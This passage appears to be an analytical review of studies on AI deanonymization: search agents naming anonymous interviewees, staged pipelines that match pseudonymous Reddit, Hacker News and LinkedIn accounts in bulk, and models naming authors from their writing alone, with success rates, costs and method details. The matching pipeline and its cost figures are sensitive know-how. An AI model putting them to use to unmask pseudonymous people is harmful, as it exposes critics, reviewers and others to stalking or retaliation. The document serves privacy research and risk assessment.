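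A low identification rate would probably protect the person behind any one interview chosen at random from the 1,250, but a searcher who wants any participant who can be embarrassed has a much easier task. At Li's price of less than $0.50 an attempt, searching all the interviews once would cost less than $625. If that identified 43 people, it would cost about $15 per person, before the cost of repeating the searches to weed out wrong names.

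The 3.4% is also likely to rise. Wen and Li obtained most of it with GPT-5.4-mini, a small and inexpensive model. Li points out that later agents may search material behind paywalls or in internal databases, and that more of the scientists will become identifiable as their papers come out. The transcripts have been public since December 2025, and at least one archive holds a copy, so taking them down now would not stop anyone from trying again with a better agent.

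## How much does web search add to what the model already knows?

An agent that names an anonymous writer may have found that person on the web, or it may have recognized them from its training and used the web only to check. The difference affects how people can protect themselves. Greylag can ask her choir to take down its member list, but she can't remove a fact from a model that has learned it. Earlier studies had not measured how much search contributes. Wen and Li could measure this with AgentDoxx, their set of synthetic interviews, because they knew every correct name and could switch search off.

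### Building 822 interviews

Wen and Li started with people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, the Reddit forum where people answer strangers' questions about their lives and jobs. They kept the 822 who had linked to at least one working page with usable facts. One language model listed the facts about each person. Another, GPT-5.4-mini, used the list to write an interview in which that person tells an AI interviewer how they use AI at work. All the interviews share eight core questions, which Wen and Li derived from ten of the real interviews Anthropic had published.

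The model had instructions to describe employers and publications without naming them. Two other models then checked for remaining identifiers, contradictions with the source facts, and answers that didn't fit the person's occupation. People reviewed every interview that either model flagged. They removed all personal names, and also had to remove the names of companies the speaker had founded and the titles of books or films the speaker had written or directed. They could keep the name of a company where the speaker only worked, so some interviews may still name an employer, which a careful anonymous writer would avoid.

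The human judges saw 50 of these synthetic interviews mixed with 50 real ones, and three of them judged each interview. They rated the synthetic interviews as real 105 times out of 150 and the real ones as real 103 times, for an overall accuracy of 49.3%.

### With search and without

The researchers tested nine models in 15 configurations. They ran two models at two levels of reasoning effort, and four models both with and without search. Every agent with search used the same search tool under the same limits, so differences in their scores reflect the models and not the search engine. All of them had explicit instructions to identify the interviewee. (When Wen and Li added an instruction to protect privacy, most of the models named far fewer people.)

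The five best configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. They used two of Google's Gemini models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning effort, and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no company can monitor its use or block a request. Stronger models would probably do better. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as a balanced model for everyday work, and the test did not include Sol, the flagship of the same series, or any model from Anthropic.

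Wen and Li scored the answers generously. An agent could list several candidates, and they counted its answer as correct if any of them was the right person. They also accepted small differences in spelling, so a stranger with a similar name could occasionally pass. A score of 48% therefore means that the agent's list included the right name, or a similar one, for about half the interviews.

Without search, three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, identified 15% to 28% of the people. Search therefore added somewhere between 19 and 33 percentage points for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, identified only 2.8% without search. On a sample of 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved, search raised its accuracy from 11.2% to 42.0%.

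Memory probably matters more for the people in this test than it would for most people. The 822 people include 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers, 101 founders and chief executives, 74 professors and 45 actors, and many of them will have appeared in news stories that models trained on. Models may also have trained on the Reddit posts in which these people introduced themselves, and could recall them even though Wen and Li removed Reddit from the search results. Greylag has never been in the news, so an agent looking for her would have to rely almost entirely on search.

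### Discovery and corroboration

Comparing scores with and without search doesn't show how an agent reached a particular answer, so Wen and Li used the search trajectories. In each round, an agent sends one or more queries and then reads the results. Wen and Li noted the round in which the person's name first appeared in the results and the round in which the agent first typed it.

A case counted as discovery if the agent typed the name only after it had appeared in the search results. For example, an agent might come across greylag on a choir's member list and then look her up. A case counted as corroboration if the agent typed the name before it appeared or in the same round. All the queries in a round go out before any results come back, so the agent can't have read the name in that round's results before typing it. An agent that typed a well-known filmmaker's name in its first query would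 be corroborating a guess from memory. Some correct answers fit neither category because the agent never searched for the name.

Kimi K3 identified 22.4% of the interviewees through corroboration and 19.1% through discovery. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 20.9% and 20.8%. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest effort had nearly the same overall accuracy, but they identified three to five times as many people through discovery as through corroboration.

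Wen and Li checked these categories by rerunning Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash on the same interviews without search. If the categories are right, the models should still succeed where they had used search only for corroboration and fail where they had relied on it for discovery.

| Model | Still correct without search: corroboration cases | Still correct without search: discovery cases |
|---|---|---|
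| Kimi K3 | 81% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 80% | 18% |

The difference is large, so the order of events is a good but imperfect guide to where a name came from. In up to a quarter of the discovery cases, the model could have named the person without searching. Across both categories, these two models would still have given around half of their correct answers without search. Removing pages from the web would therefore do much less to protect these interviewees from Kimi K3 than from Gemini.

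*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines the same problem in search agents generally, starting with BrowseComp, a popular test of hard-to-find facts. One model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly given four tries and no tools. On a version of the test with a fixed collection of pages, more than half of the agents' queries came from the models' own guesses rather than anything they had retrieved. When the researchers removed every page that supported the right answer, the models' average accuracy was 6.2%. It was 26.1% when they couldn't search at all, so searching had led them away from answers they would otherwise have got right.

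The researchers left misleading near misses in the collection, so an ordinary web search may be less misleading. But an agent faces much the same problem when its target has no public page, which may be true of greylag. AgentDoxx can't measure how often this leads to a wrong name, because everyone in it has a page.

*LiveBrowseComp* also includes 335 new questions about obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% correctly. With search, the models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, well below their scores of 51% to 77% on the older questions, although human searchers found the two sets equally hard. Agents can evidently find things they did not already know, but older tests overstate this ability. A deanonymization test could use the same design, with people whose public pages are newer than the models.

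### Finding the right page

In AgentDoxx, the agents had more trouble finding the right person than recognizing them. Even in the best configuration, the person appeared in the search results for only 53.3% of the interviews. When the person did appear, the agents named them correctly 91.2% of the time.

That second figure is partly circular, because an agent that guesses a name from memory and then searches for it will see the name in its results and give it as the answer. But GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick almost never searched for the interviewee by name, and they still identified more than 88% and 80.2%, respectively, of the people who appeared in their results. Recognizing someone on a page seems fairly easy even for older models.

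The two models that Wen and Li ran at different levels of reasoning effort show the same thing.

| Configuration | Person appeared in results | Agent gave the right name | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal effort | 26.6% | 24.8% | 93% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 43.1% | 38.7% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 42.0% | 38.9% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort | 53.3% | 48.1% | 90% |

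More reasoning raised the first two columns together and left the last almost unchanged, which suggests that it helped the agents find the right page but did little to help them use it. Searching longer did not reliably help. The five best configurations averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview and were almost equally accurate.

If GPT-5.6 Terra had correctly identified every person who appeared in its search results, its accuracy would have risen by only about five points. For the other 47% of interviews, the right person never appeared in the results. Better search tools, or access to databases that ordinary search engines don't cover, could therefore raise success rates much more than better judgment could. These missing results also mean that practical obscurity still protects people who rarely appear in searches.

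When agents had the right person in their results but did not give that person as their answer, they named someone else 81.6% of the time. This happened in about 7% of all cases in which the right person had appeared.

### Confident answers

Each agent also had to rate its confidence in every name it gave. For Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and both versions of GPT-5.6 Terra, between 18% and 45% of all names were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the names marked as high or very high confidence, between 89% and 97% were correct.

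The improvement is a little less dramatic than it looks. DeepSeek-V4 Flash gave 2,087 names for 822 interviews, so no more than 39% of its names could have been right even if it had identified everyone. Much of what the filter removed was the extra names listed for each interview. Precision after filtering is still high, and a searcher gets it without checking anything by hand.

This matters most to someone with many targets. Someone looking only for greylag gains little if the agent isn't confident about her, but someone who wants to expose any critics he can find among 10,000 anonymous texts can ignore the uncertain answers and keep the rest. Suppose his agent confidently names 40% of the writers and 95% of those names are correct, which is close to how Kimi K3 performed. If everyone could be found, he would have 4,000 names, 3,800 of them correct.

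AgentDoxx includes only writers who can be found, so its precision of 89% to 97% is a best case. Precision would fall if many of the writers couldn't be found.

Confidence labels are also much less useful for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it marked a name as very high confidence, but only 44% of the time when it marked one as high confidence. A searcher who used the same cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Kimi K3 would accept many wrong names. For GPT-5 Mini, only 44.2% of the confident names were correct at minimal reasoning effort, and more reasoning raised this to 69.2%.

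Removing search affected the models' confidence labels differently. Kimi K3 gave confident names for 39.4% of the interviews with search and 12.3% without, but its confident names were just as reliable without search. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became less cautious without search. It marked 60.5% of its names as high or very high confidence, up from 14.9% with search, and the precision of its very-high-confidence names fell from 99% to 55%.

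Other research confirms that confidence depends heavily on the model and the task. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that search made a small model more overconfident. On one set of questions, its average confidence in wrong answers rose from 88% without search to 95% after it was trained to use a search tool. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, found that search helped with questions about the economy and sports but often made no difference, or did harm, on questions about politics and science. When Desai and colleagues asked models to name authors from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most confident model and the least accurate.

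A searcher with many targets can still use an agent's stated confidence if sorting by it puts the right answers near the top, even when it is inaccurate as a probability. In the tests described in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents were consistently too confident, but their confidence was still useful for ranking.

### Public people and a model's prose

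The rate of 47% to 48% applies to people who chose to introduce themselves to strangers and link to pages about themselves. As Wen and Li acknowledge, it is weak evidence about the general population. The facts in each interview also came from public web pages that an agent could in principle find, whereas a real interviewee talks about many things that nobody has put online.

The results on real interviews give some idea of the difference. Wen and Li matched only 3.4% of them, and Li and colleagues matched 4.2%. Part of the gap comes from stricter rules for counting a match. The rest could come from the interviewees' smaller public presence or from how little they revealed, but these causes can't be separated using the two data sets.

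Even within AgentDoxx, some groups were much easier to identify than others. Averaged over all the configurations, the agents correctly and confidently named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Of the names they gave confidently, 90% were right for professors and 48% for actors. Wen and Li's explanation is that a professor's institution, research area and publications together point to one person, while many actors share each film credit. But the interviews also revealed less about the actors. They contained about a quarter of the facts on an actor's list, compared with 44% for journalists, probably because film roles seldom come up in a conversation about AI at work. Actors may be harder to find, or the model that wrote their interviews may have included fewer clues.

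## Can pseudonymous accounts be matched in bulk?

An agent that searches the web investigates one person at a time. Someone who already has two lists, such as the LinkedIn profiles of a company's staff and the accounts on a programmers' forum, can compare them directly without searching the web. Lermen and colleagues built a system for this. It takes one profile and a pool of candidates, and either picks a candidate or abstains. Using fixed lists let them run larger tests than they could with their web-searching agent and measure what each part of the method contributed.

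### Four stages

They modeled the system on the Netflix attack of 2008 and called its stages extract, search, reason and calibrate.

| Stage | Netflix attack | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Unnecessary, because the data already consisted of titles, ratings and dates | A model reads the posts and summarizes what they reveal about the writer |
| Search | A formula scores every record by its overlap with the known facts | A program compares the summaries by meaning and keeps a shortlist |
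| Reason | No equivalent, since the top-scoring record was the only candidate | A model reads the shortlist and picks the best match, which a second model may check |
| Calibrate | The attack accepts the top record only if it leads by a wide margin | The system accepts only the matches that a model rates as most plausible |

Extraction makes ordinary prose usable for matching. It could reduce greylag's three years of posts to a few lines about a hospital laboratory, a sheep farm and a choir.

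The search stage uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. A program can compare one embedding with tens of thousands of others using very little computation. The embedding of a post about night shifts with blood samples can be close to that of the job title "biomedical scientist" even though the two share no words, whereas the Netflix formula would have needed an exact match.

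Embeddings are better at producing a shortlist than at identifying the right account. In one of the Reddit tests, the right account ranked first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time. The reasoning stage can find the right account in some of the cases where it was shortlisted but not ranked first.

Lermen and colleagues illustrate the last two stages with invented reviews of an invented film, *Neon Horizon*. The target gave it 7 out of 10 and loved one actor in a rooftop fight. Candidate A gave it 8 and praised the visuals. Candidate B gave it 6, but thought the same actor carried the film and raved about the rooftop scene. Candidate C gave it 3 and thought the actor was miscast. By rating alone, A and B are equally close to the target. The model picks B with 0.85 confidence, because A mentions neither the actor nor the scene and C disagrees about the actor. A second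 model compares fuller reviews from the target and B, finds that both also mention the neon lighting, and confirms the match with 0.94 confidence. The system reports B only if the second score is above the searcher's chosen threshold.

### From a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account

In the first experiment, the searcher knows a person's identity and wants to find their pseudonymous account, as a stalker or a suspicious employer might. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then searched for the matching accounts among about 89,000 active users.

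For comparison, they adapted the Netflix attack to a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. The adapted attack scores two profiles by dividing the total weight of their shared attributes by the total weight of all attributes found in either profile. An attribute shared by *c* users has a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), so an attribute shared by ten users counts nearly four times as much as one shared by 10,000.

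| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full method found about 445 of the 987 accounts and made four or five wrong matches. The adapted Netflix attack found one account. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of the people, but its scores did not help distinguish those cases from its mistakes.

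The increase from 4.4% to 45.1% exaggerates what reasoning adds. Search alone had only about 43 correct matches, so a single mistake would put it below 99% precision, and its recall at that level depends on where its first error happened to come. Reasoning roughly triples recall at 98% precision and doubles it at 90%. The 45.1% is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same test and does not explain the difference.

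Everyone in this experiment had an account to find. A stalker usually doesn't know whether his victim has one.

### Film fans on Reddit

The second experiment linked accounts without naming anyone. Lermen and colleagues selected 9,781 people who had posted in 2024 both in Reddit's largest general film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each person's posts in the large forum as one account and those in the smaller forums as another. A model converted the posts into film reviews with titles, dates and estimated ratings, and left out everything else about the writer.

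With so little information, the system linked only 8.5% of the accounts at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. The share it linked depended heavily on how many films a person had mentioned in both accounts.

| Films in common | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | People linked at 90% precision (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% | 147 |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% | 310 |
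| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% | 259 |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% | 116 |

Someone who discusses ten of the same films under two names has a nearly even chance of being linked. But few people do that, and about 86% of those the system linked had fewer than ten films in common. In CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the study suggests that even a little identifying information can be enough to link two accounts. The top row of the table supports him, though the chance was only about one in 32 for people with one film in common.

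The comparison with the Netflix attack, which had a recall of 0% at 99% precision here, seems less even than Lermen and colleagues suggest. They regard it as clean because both methods start from the same extracted titles, ratings and dates. But in the *Neon Horizon* example, the models also read what the reviewers wrote about the film, which the older method cannot use.

### Reddit histories a year apart

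In the third experiment, the researchers split each person's whole comment history into two halves separated by a one-year gap. Each person had been active for at least three years and had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap. The system had to match 5,000 earlier halves with the right later halves in a pool of 10,000, of which 5,000 belonged to other people.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
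|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Search | 38.3% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Search and reasoning | 47.8% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| Search, reasoning and tournament | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |

The tournament is another way to calibrate. A model picks the more plausible of two proposed matches, and a program turns the wins and losses into ratings, much as in competitive chess. Since each round pairs matches with similar ratings, fifteen rounds took about 37,500 comparisons, while comparing every match with every other would have taken about 12.5 million.

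The tournament only sorts existing matches, so the rise from 47.8% to 67.3% comes entirely from a better ranking of which guesses to trust. Because it needs a large batch of targets, it suits a company or government working through thousands of accounts but is useless to a stalker with one victim. On the film data, however, it cut recall at 90% precision from 8.7% to 3.6%, perhaps because a smaller model was judging the work of a stronger one.

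The paper's best-known figure, "up to 68% recall at 90% precision", probably comes from this experiment. The abstract doesn't say which experiment produced it, but the closest result from a full-size test is the 67.3% above. The LinkedIn experiment reached 68.3%, but only when the researchers cut the pool to 1,000 accounts. Lermen and colleagues' abstract for ICLR, a machine learning conference, covers only the LinkedIn and film experiments and omits the 68%, which also suggests that the figure came from this one. If so, it measures how often the method linked two halves of the same Reddit history, without naming anyone. It is easily confused with the 67% of Hacker News users whom the web-searching agent did name, also at 90% precision.

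### The Netflix attack on its own data

An algorithm that once singled out 99% of Netflix records found almost nobody in these experiments. Ko and colleagues compared it with AI agents on the kind of data it was designed for. They drew three random samples of 1,000 Netflix subscribers and gave each method a few of a subscriber's ratings with errors added. Each rating had a 50% chance of being off by one star, and the dates were off by up to 21 days. The agents had plain-language instructions and could run code but not access the web.

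| Known ratings | Classical method, dates within 14 days | Classical method, dates within 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% ± 0.7 | 97.3% ± 3.5 |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% ± 3.8 | 93.1% ± 8.4 |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% ± 2.2 | 97.3% ± 2.8 |
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% ± 5.0 | 53.3% ± 19.2 |

With eight ratings, the old algorithm is nearly perfect and the agents can add almost nothing. Its failure on Hacker News and Reddit is therefore probably due more to its input than to its matching. To run it on those sites, Lermen and colleagues had to reduce people's posts to a list of attributes or, in the third experiment, a list of the forums where they had commented. If so, most of the language models' advantage in those tests came from being able to use prose at all.

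With two ratings, GPT-5 does show better judgment than the classical method, leading it by 19 percentage points. That lead is measured against 60.2%, the result for the version of the classical method that allows for date errors as large as the ones Ko and colleagues introduced. This is a fairer comparison than the 56.0% cited in the paper's abstract, which gives a lead of 23 points. Claude 4.5 did no better than the classical method, and its results varied widely from one draw to the next. In failed and low-confidence runs, Ko and colleagues found that Claude often did not choose between several plausible records, while GPT-5 more consistently broke ties using weak evidence such as how close the dates were.

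A pool of 1,000 is also far smaller than the original release, which had 480,189 subscribers. Two imprecise ratings would match far more people there, and Ko and colleagues did not test how well an agent could choose among them.

### Larger pools

Recall falls as the pool of accounts grows, because more candidates resemble the target and the right account is more likely to miss the shortlist. Lermen and colleagues measured this in the LinkedIn experiment by varying the number of Hacker News accounts. They fitted a line to the results and extended it to pools larger than any they had tested.

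| Accounts in the pool | Search and reasoning, recall at 90% precision | Search alone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% | Measured |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% | Measured |
| 1 million | 45.1% | 12.1% | Extrapolated |
| 10 million | 36.2% | 0% | Extrapolated |
| 100 million | 27.4% | 0% | Extrapolated |

For search with reasoning, the line is

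recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*)

where *N* is the number of accounts. Every tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points. The losses between 10,000 and 89,000 accounts fit this well, so the projection for one million, about eleven times the largest pool tested, is plausible. The projection for 100 million goes more than a thousand times beyond the data. A straight line also can't hold indefinitely. The one for search alone reaches zero at about seven million accounts, and since recall can't be negative, the true curve has to flatten out somewhere.

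For the split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues project about 35% recall at 90% precision with a million candidates. They extrapolated from a line fitted to only three pool sizes, the largest of which was 10,000, and they warn that the projection has large margins of error. In an online summary, they write more confidently that, with enough computing power, these methods would already scale to entire platforms. The measurements support that claim for a site the size of Hacker News, but for a site the size of Reddit it rests on the extrapolation.

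The projections also assume that the additional accounts are as easy to rule out as the ones already in the pool. Greylag, for example, would be easier to find among 100,000 programmers than among 1,000 hospital laboratory workers. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes a test in which models had to identify who wrote a scientific paper from its title and abstract, given five candidates. Recall was 61% when the four wrong candidates came from one research database and 51% when they came from another, which supplied researchers who were harder to tell apart.

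### When almost nobody has a match

In all of these results, every target has a match in the pool. The estimate of 9% recall when only one target in 10,000 has a match is based on the split Reddit histories and another 5,000 histories without a match. As matches became rarer, recall at 90% precision leveled off at about 9% instead of falling to zero, which Lermen and colleagues call surprising.

Recall levels off largely because the test has only 5,000 unmatchable histories. Once the confidence threshold is high enough to exclude all of them, the measured false-alarm rate is zero, and making matches rarer no longer affects the calculated precision. The 9% is roughly the share of true matches that scored higher than every unmatchable history. A larger test would probably include an unmatchable history that scored even higher, and recall would fall.

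To reach 90% precision at that level of recall, the system could raise only about one false alarm per million unmatchable targets. Confirming the claim would therefore take about three million such targets, rather than 5,000. Lermen and colleagues say that rerunning the attack often enough for accurate estimates would cost too much. They also left out the tournament, their strongest method, because its ratings depend on which other targets are in the batch.

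Even if the 9% is right, a searcher would have to process about 111,000 accounts for each correct match. A government looking for any critic it can identify might accept that, but a searcher with one target would nearly always fail to identify that person.

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a more rigorous way to calibrate re-identification attacks, with statistical guarantees. It also reports separately how often the right person is missing from the candidate pool.

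### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the people in these tests weren't trying to hide. One commenter on a copy of the summary by Lermen and colleagues asked for a test on users who were trying to stay anonymous. Another suggested that the redacted Anthropic interviews came closest to a proper test. But the researchers attacked those interviews with the web-searching agent, not in bulk, so none of the evidence about bulk matching involves people known to be hiding.

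Lermen and colleagues reply that the method worked in three quite different settings, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the quirks of one. This is reasonable evidence that it works on more than one kind of text, but all three settings share this weakness. Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers, made a narrower claim when he told CyberScoop that people are no longer safe if their security depends on nobody ever spending hours or days investigating them. The experiments support this better than they support any claim about people whom a patient investigator couldn't identify from their posts.

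Lermen and colleagues removed usernames from the profiles in the LinkedIn experiment, however, which biases the results toward underestimating what a real searcher could do. A real searcher could use usernames, and according to *Profiling for Pennies*, many people use the same or similar nicknames and profile pictures on several platforms.

The second objection is that the split accounts came from people who weren't trying to keep the two halves apart. Lermen and colleagues accept that people might behave differently on truly separate platforms, and the film experiment suggests how much this could matter. When the system had only film reviews from different forums, recall at 90% precision was 8.5%, compared with 67.3% for whole histories. For people who keep their subjects strictly separate, recall would probably be close to the lower figure, or below it.

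The models may also have memorized some of the accounts, although Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training data does not include LinkedIn profiles. They argue against memorization on the grounds that more reasoning improved the results. This argument is weak because reasoning also helps models recall, and it is weaker still for the LinkedIn experiment, where more effort made no difference at 90% precision. The third experiment provides a better argument, because the model that chose among the candidates saw short lists of traits and none of the original comments, which left it little text to recognize. Lermen and colleagues add that even with memorization, the danger would be just as real for people on platforms whose posts are in the training data.

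### Tests with newer models

No one appears to have repeated the three experiments with newer models. Lermen and colleagues used models from late 2025, and without their code or data, another team would have to rebuild everything. Wen and Li tested more recent models, but on web search rather than bulk matching.

The closest later work is *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026). They studied services that pass people's prompts to an AI company without revealing who sent them. The company can still read the prompts, and it may have years of earlier conversations from the same people under their own accounts. Pham and colleagues tested whether the company could match the anonymous conversations to those accounts. They assigned each anonymous conversation to whoever had written the most similar earlier one, using a newer embedding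 model to measure similarity. This corresponds to the search stage, without a model to reason about the candidates.

They set the threshold so that the system falsely matched no more than 10% of the users it had never seen before. At that threshold, it correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers who used coding agents, and for up to 10% of several hundred to 1,500 users of a general chatbot. The programmers were probably easier to match because they tend to return to the same projects. The chatbot conversations were also short, with a median of 45 words from the user.

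This is a much looser standard than 99% precision. If half of the chatbot users were new to the company, it would misidentify at least half of the people it claimed to recognize. But a company that wants to target advertising might not mind. People also often tell a chatbot things they would never post on a forum, even under a pseudonym.

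## Can a model name an author from the writing alone?

Stylometry identifies authors by measurable writing habits, such as sentence length, punctuation, and how often they use small words like "upon". In 1964 two statisticians used such words to work out who had written the disputed *Federalist* papers. In 2013 the computer scientist Patrick Juola compared a detective novel by the unknown "Robert Galbraith" with books by a few established writers, and J. K. Rowling's was the closest match. In both cases the analysts had a short list of candidates and plenty of writing by each.

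Style is hard to separate from subject matter. If greylag often writes "ewe" and "centrifuge", her word counts reflect where she grew up and where she works as much as how she writes. Even her sentence length may change between a complaint about the trams and a memory of the farm. The difference matters for her protection because software that rephrases her posts will still leave them about lambs and blood samples.

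Subject matter can narrow the list of possible authors with very little help from style. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* tested whether a model could pick the right author from five candidates. Given only a title and abstract, the model ranked the right author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so something about the task seems to have misled the humans, and chance is the better baseline.

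The model also produced shortlists, each with just enough candidates to account for half of its confidence. The last column shows how often a random shortlist of the same average length would include the right author.

| Wrong candidates | Average shortlist | Included the right author | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From unrelated fields | 1.82 names | 84% | 36% |
| From related work (Semantic Scholar) | 1.95 names | 62% | 39% |
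| From closely related work (OpenAlex) | 2.78 names | 51% | 56% |

The model was good at ruling out people from the wrong field, but it did no better than chance among close colleagues. That result, in the last row, doesn't support the paper's conclusion that signs of authorship persist even among closely matched candidates. However, this test used open-weight models from 2024, and newer models do far better with far less help.

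### One text and no search

Desai and colleagues gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web search or other tools, no list of candidates and no writing samples, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

The researchers used 18,677 texts of six kinds. For two kinds, nobody had published the writers' identities: the 15,136 reviews that 3,342 reviewers wrote for ICML 2020, and 398 reviews that six volunteers had written for other conferences. The rest appeared online after September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author, excluding its rare refusals.

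| Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Volunteers' reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Language-technology papers (any coauthor) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments (username) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
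| Published journal reviews | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

A random guess among the ICML reviewers would be right about once in 3,300. Fable 5.2 scored highest on every kind of text, and on Reddit it scored nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5, which is only seven weeks older. DeepSeek, the only open-weight model tested here, scored far lower, although other open-weight models did better from memory on the more public people in AgentDoxx.

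The models can't have memorized the ICML reviews along with their authors' names. On the public texts, Opus 5.5's results are the least likely to reflect memorization. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the texts, so its 31% on Reddit is free of contamination only if its announced knowledge cutoff of June 2026 is accurate.

The score on published journal reviews is low partly because about half of them appear to be AI-written, according to Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Models could name the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the reviews Pangram flagged. Fable 5.2's score rises to 39% when the flagged reviews are excluded. It scored 78% on reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals.

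A list of candidates makes identification much easier. ICML had posted the names of 3,672 of its reviewers online. When Fable 5.2 had to choose from this list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so only 84% of the reviews were by someone on it. For those reviews, Fable 5.2 named the right person about nine times out of ten.

Fable 5.2's stated confidence was also a good guide to whether its answers were right. On the public texts, it gave a confidence of 25% or more for only a quarter of its answers, but 87% of those were right, and they made up about four-fifths of its correct answers. The cutoff can be this low because Fable 5.2 is underconfident. Its confidence averaged 17%, while 27% of its answers were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong names given with a confidence of 80% or more. The 25% cutoff works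 less well for other models. Of the answers that met it, 76% were right for Opus 5.5, just over half for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 7% for DeepSeek.

This is a harder test of precision than AgentDoxx, because many of the texts are by writers the models had barely encountered. But published authors and forum regulars also make up a large share of the sample, and the 87% would probably be lower with fewer of them.

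### Whom the models recognize

The risk falls mainly on people who have already written a lot online. On Reddit, accuracy rose steeply with the number of posts and comments a person had made in the same forum in the year to May 2026.

| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
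| 201 to 500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Nearly a third of the comments came from people who had posted more than 200 times in one forum in a year, and the overall figure of 31% would be lower in a sample with fewer such regulars. Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the 860 users at least once. The model also did better in some forums than in others, naming the writers of 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers but only 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers may train on more text from programming forums because it helps models write code.

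They also found a more direct way to predict who is exposed. In a separate query, they gave the model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed none of the ICML reviews by reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those by reviewers it rated 3. For Reddit, they paired accounts that Opus 5.5 had identified with accounts it had not. The identified account had the higher familiarity rating in 89% of pairs and more posting activity in 78%.

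Among the ICML reviewers, publication record only weakly predicted how often Fable 5.2 identified someone. The correlation was 0.13 for number of papers and 0.11 for number of citations. It was somewhat higher, at 0.31, for how often the person's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a public collection of training text. A searcher could therefore use such a collection to estimate in advance which people a model is likely to recognize, but those people can't easily tell from their own publication records.

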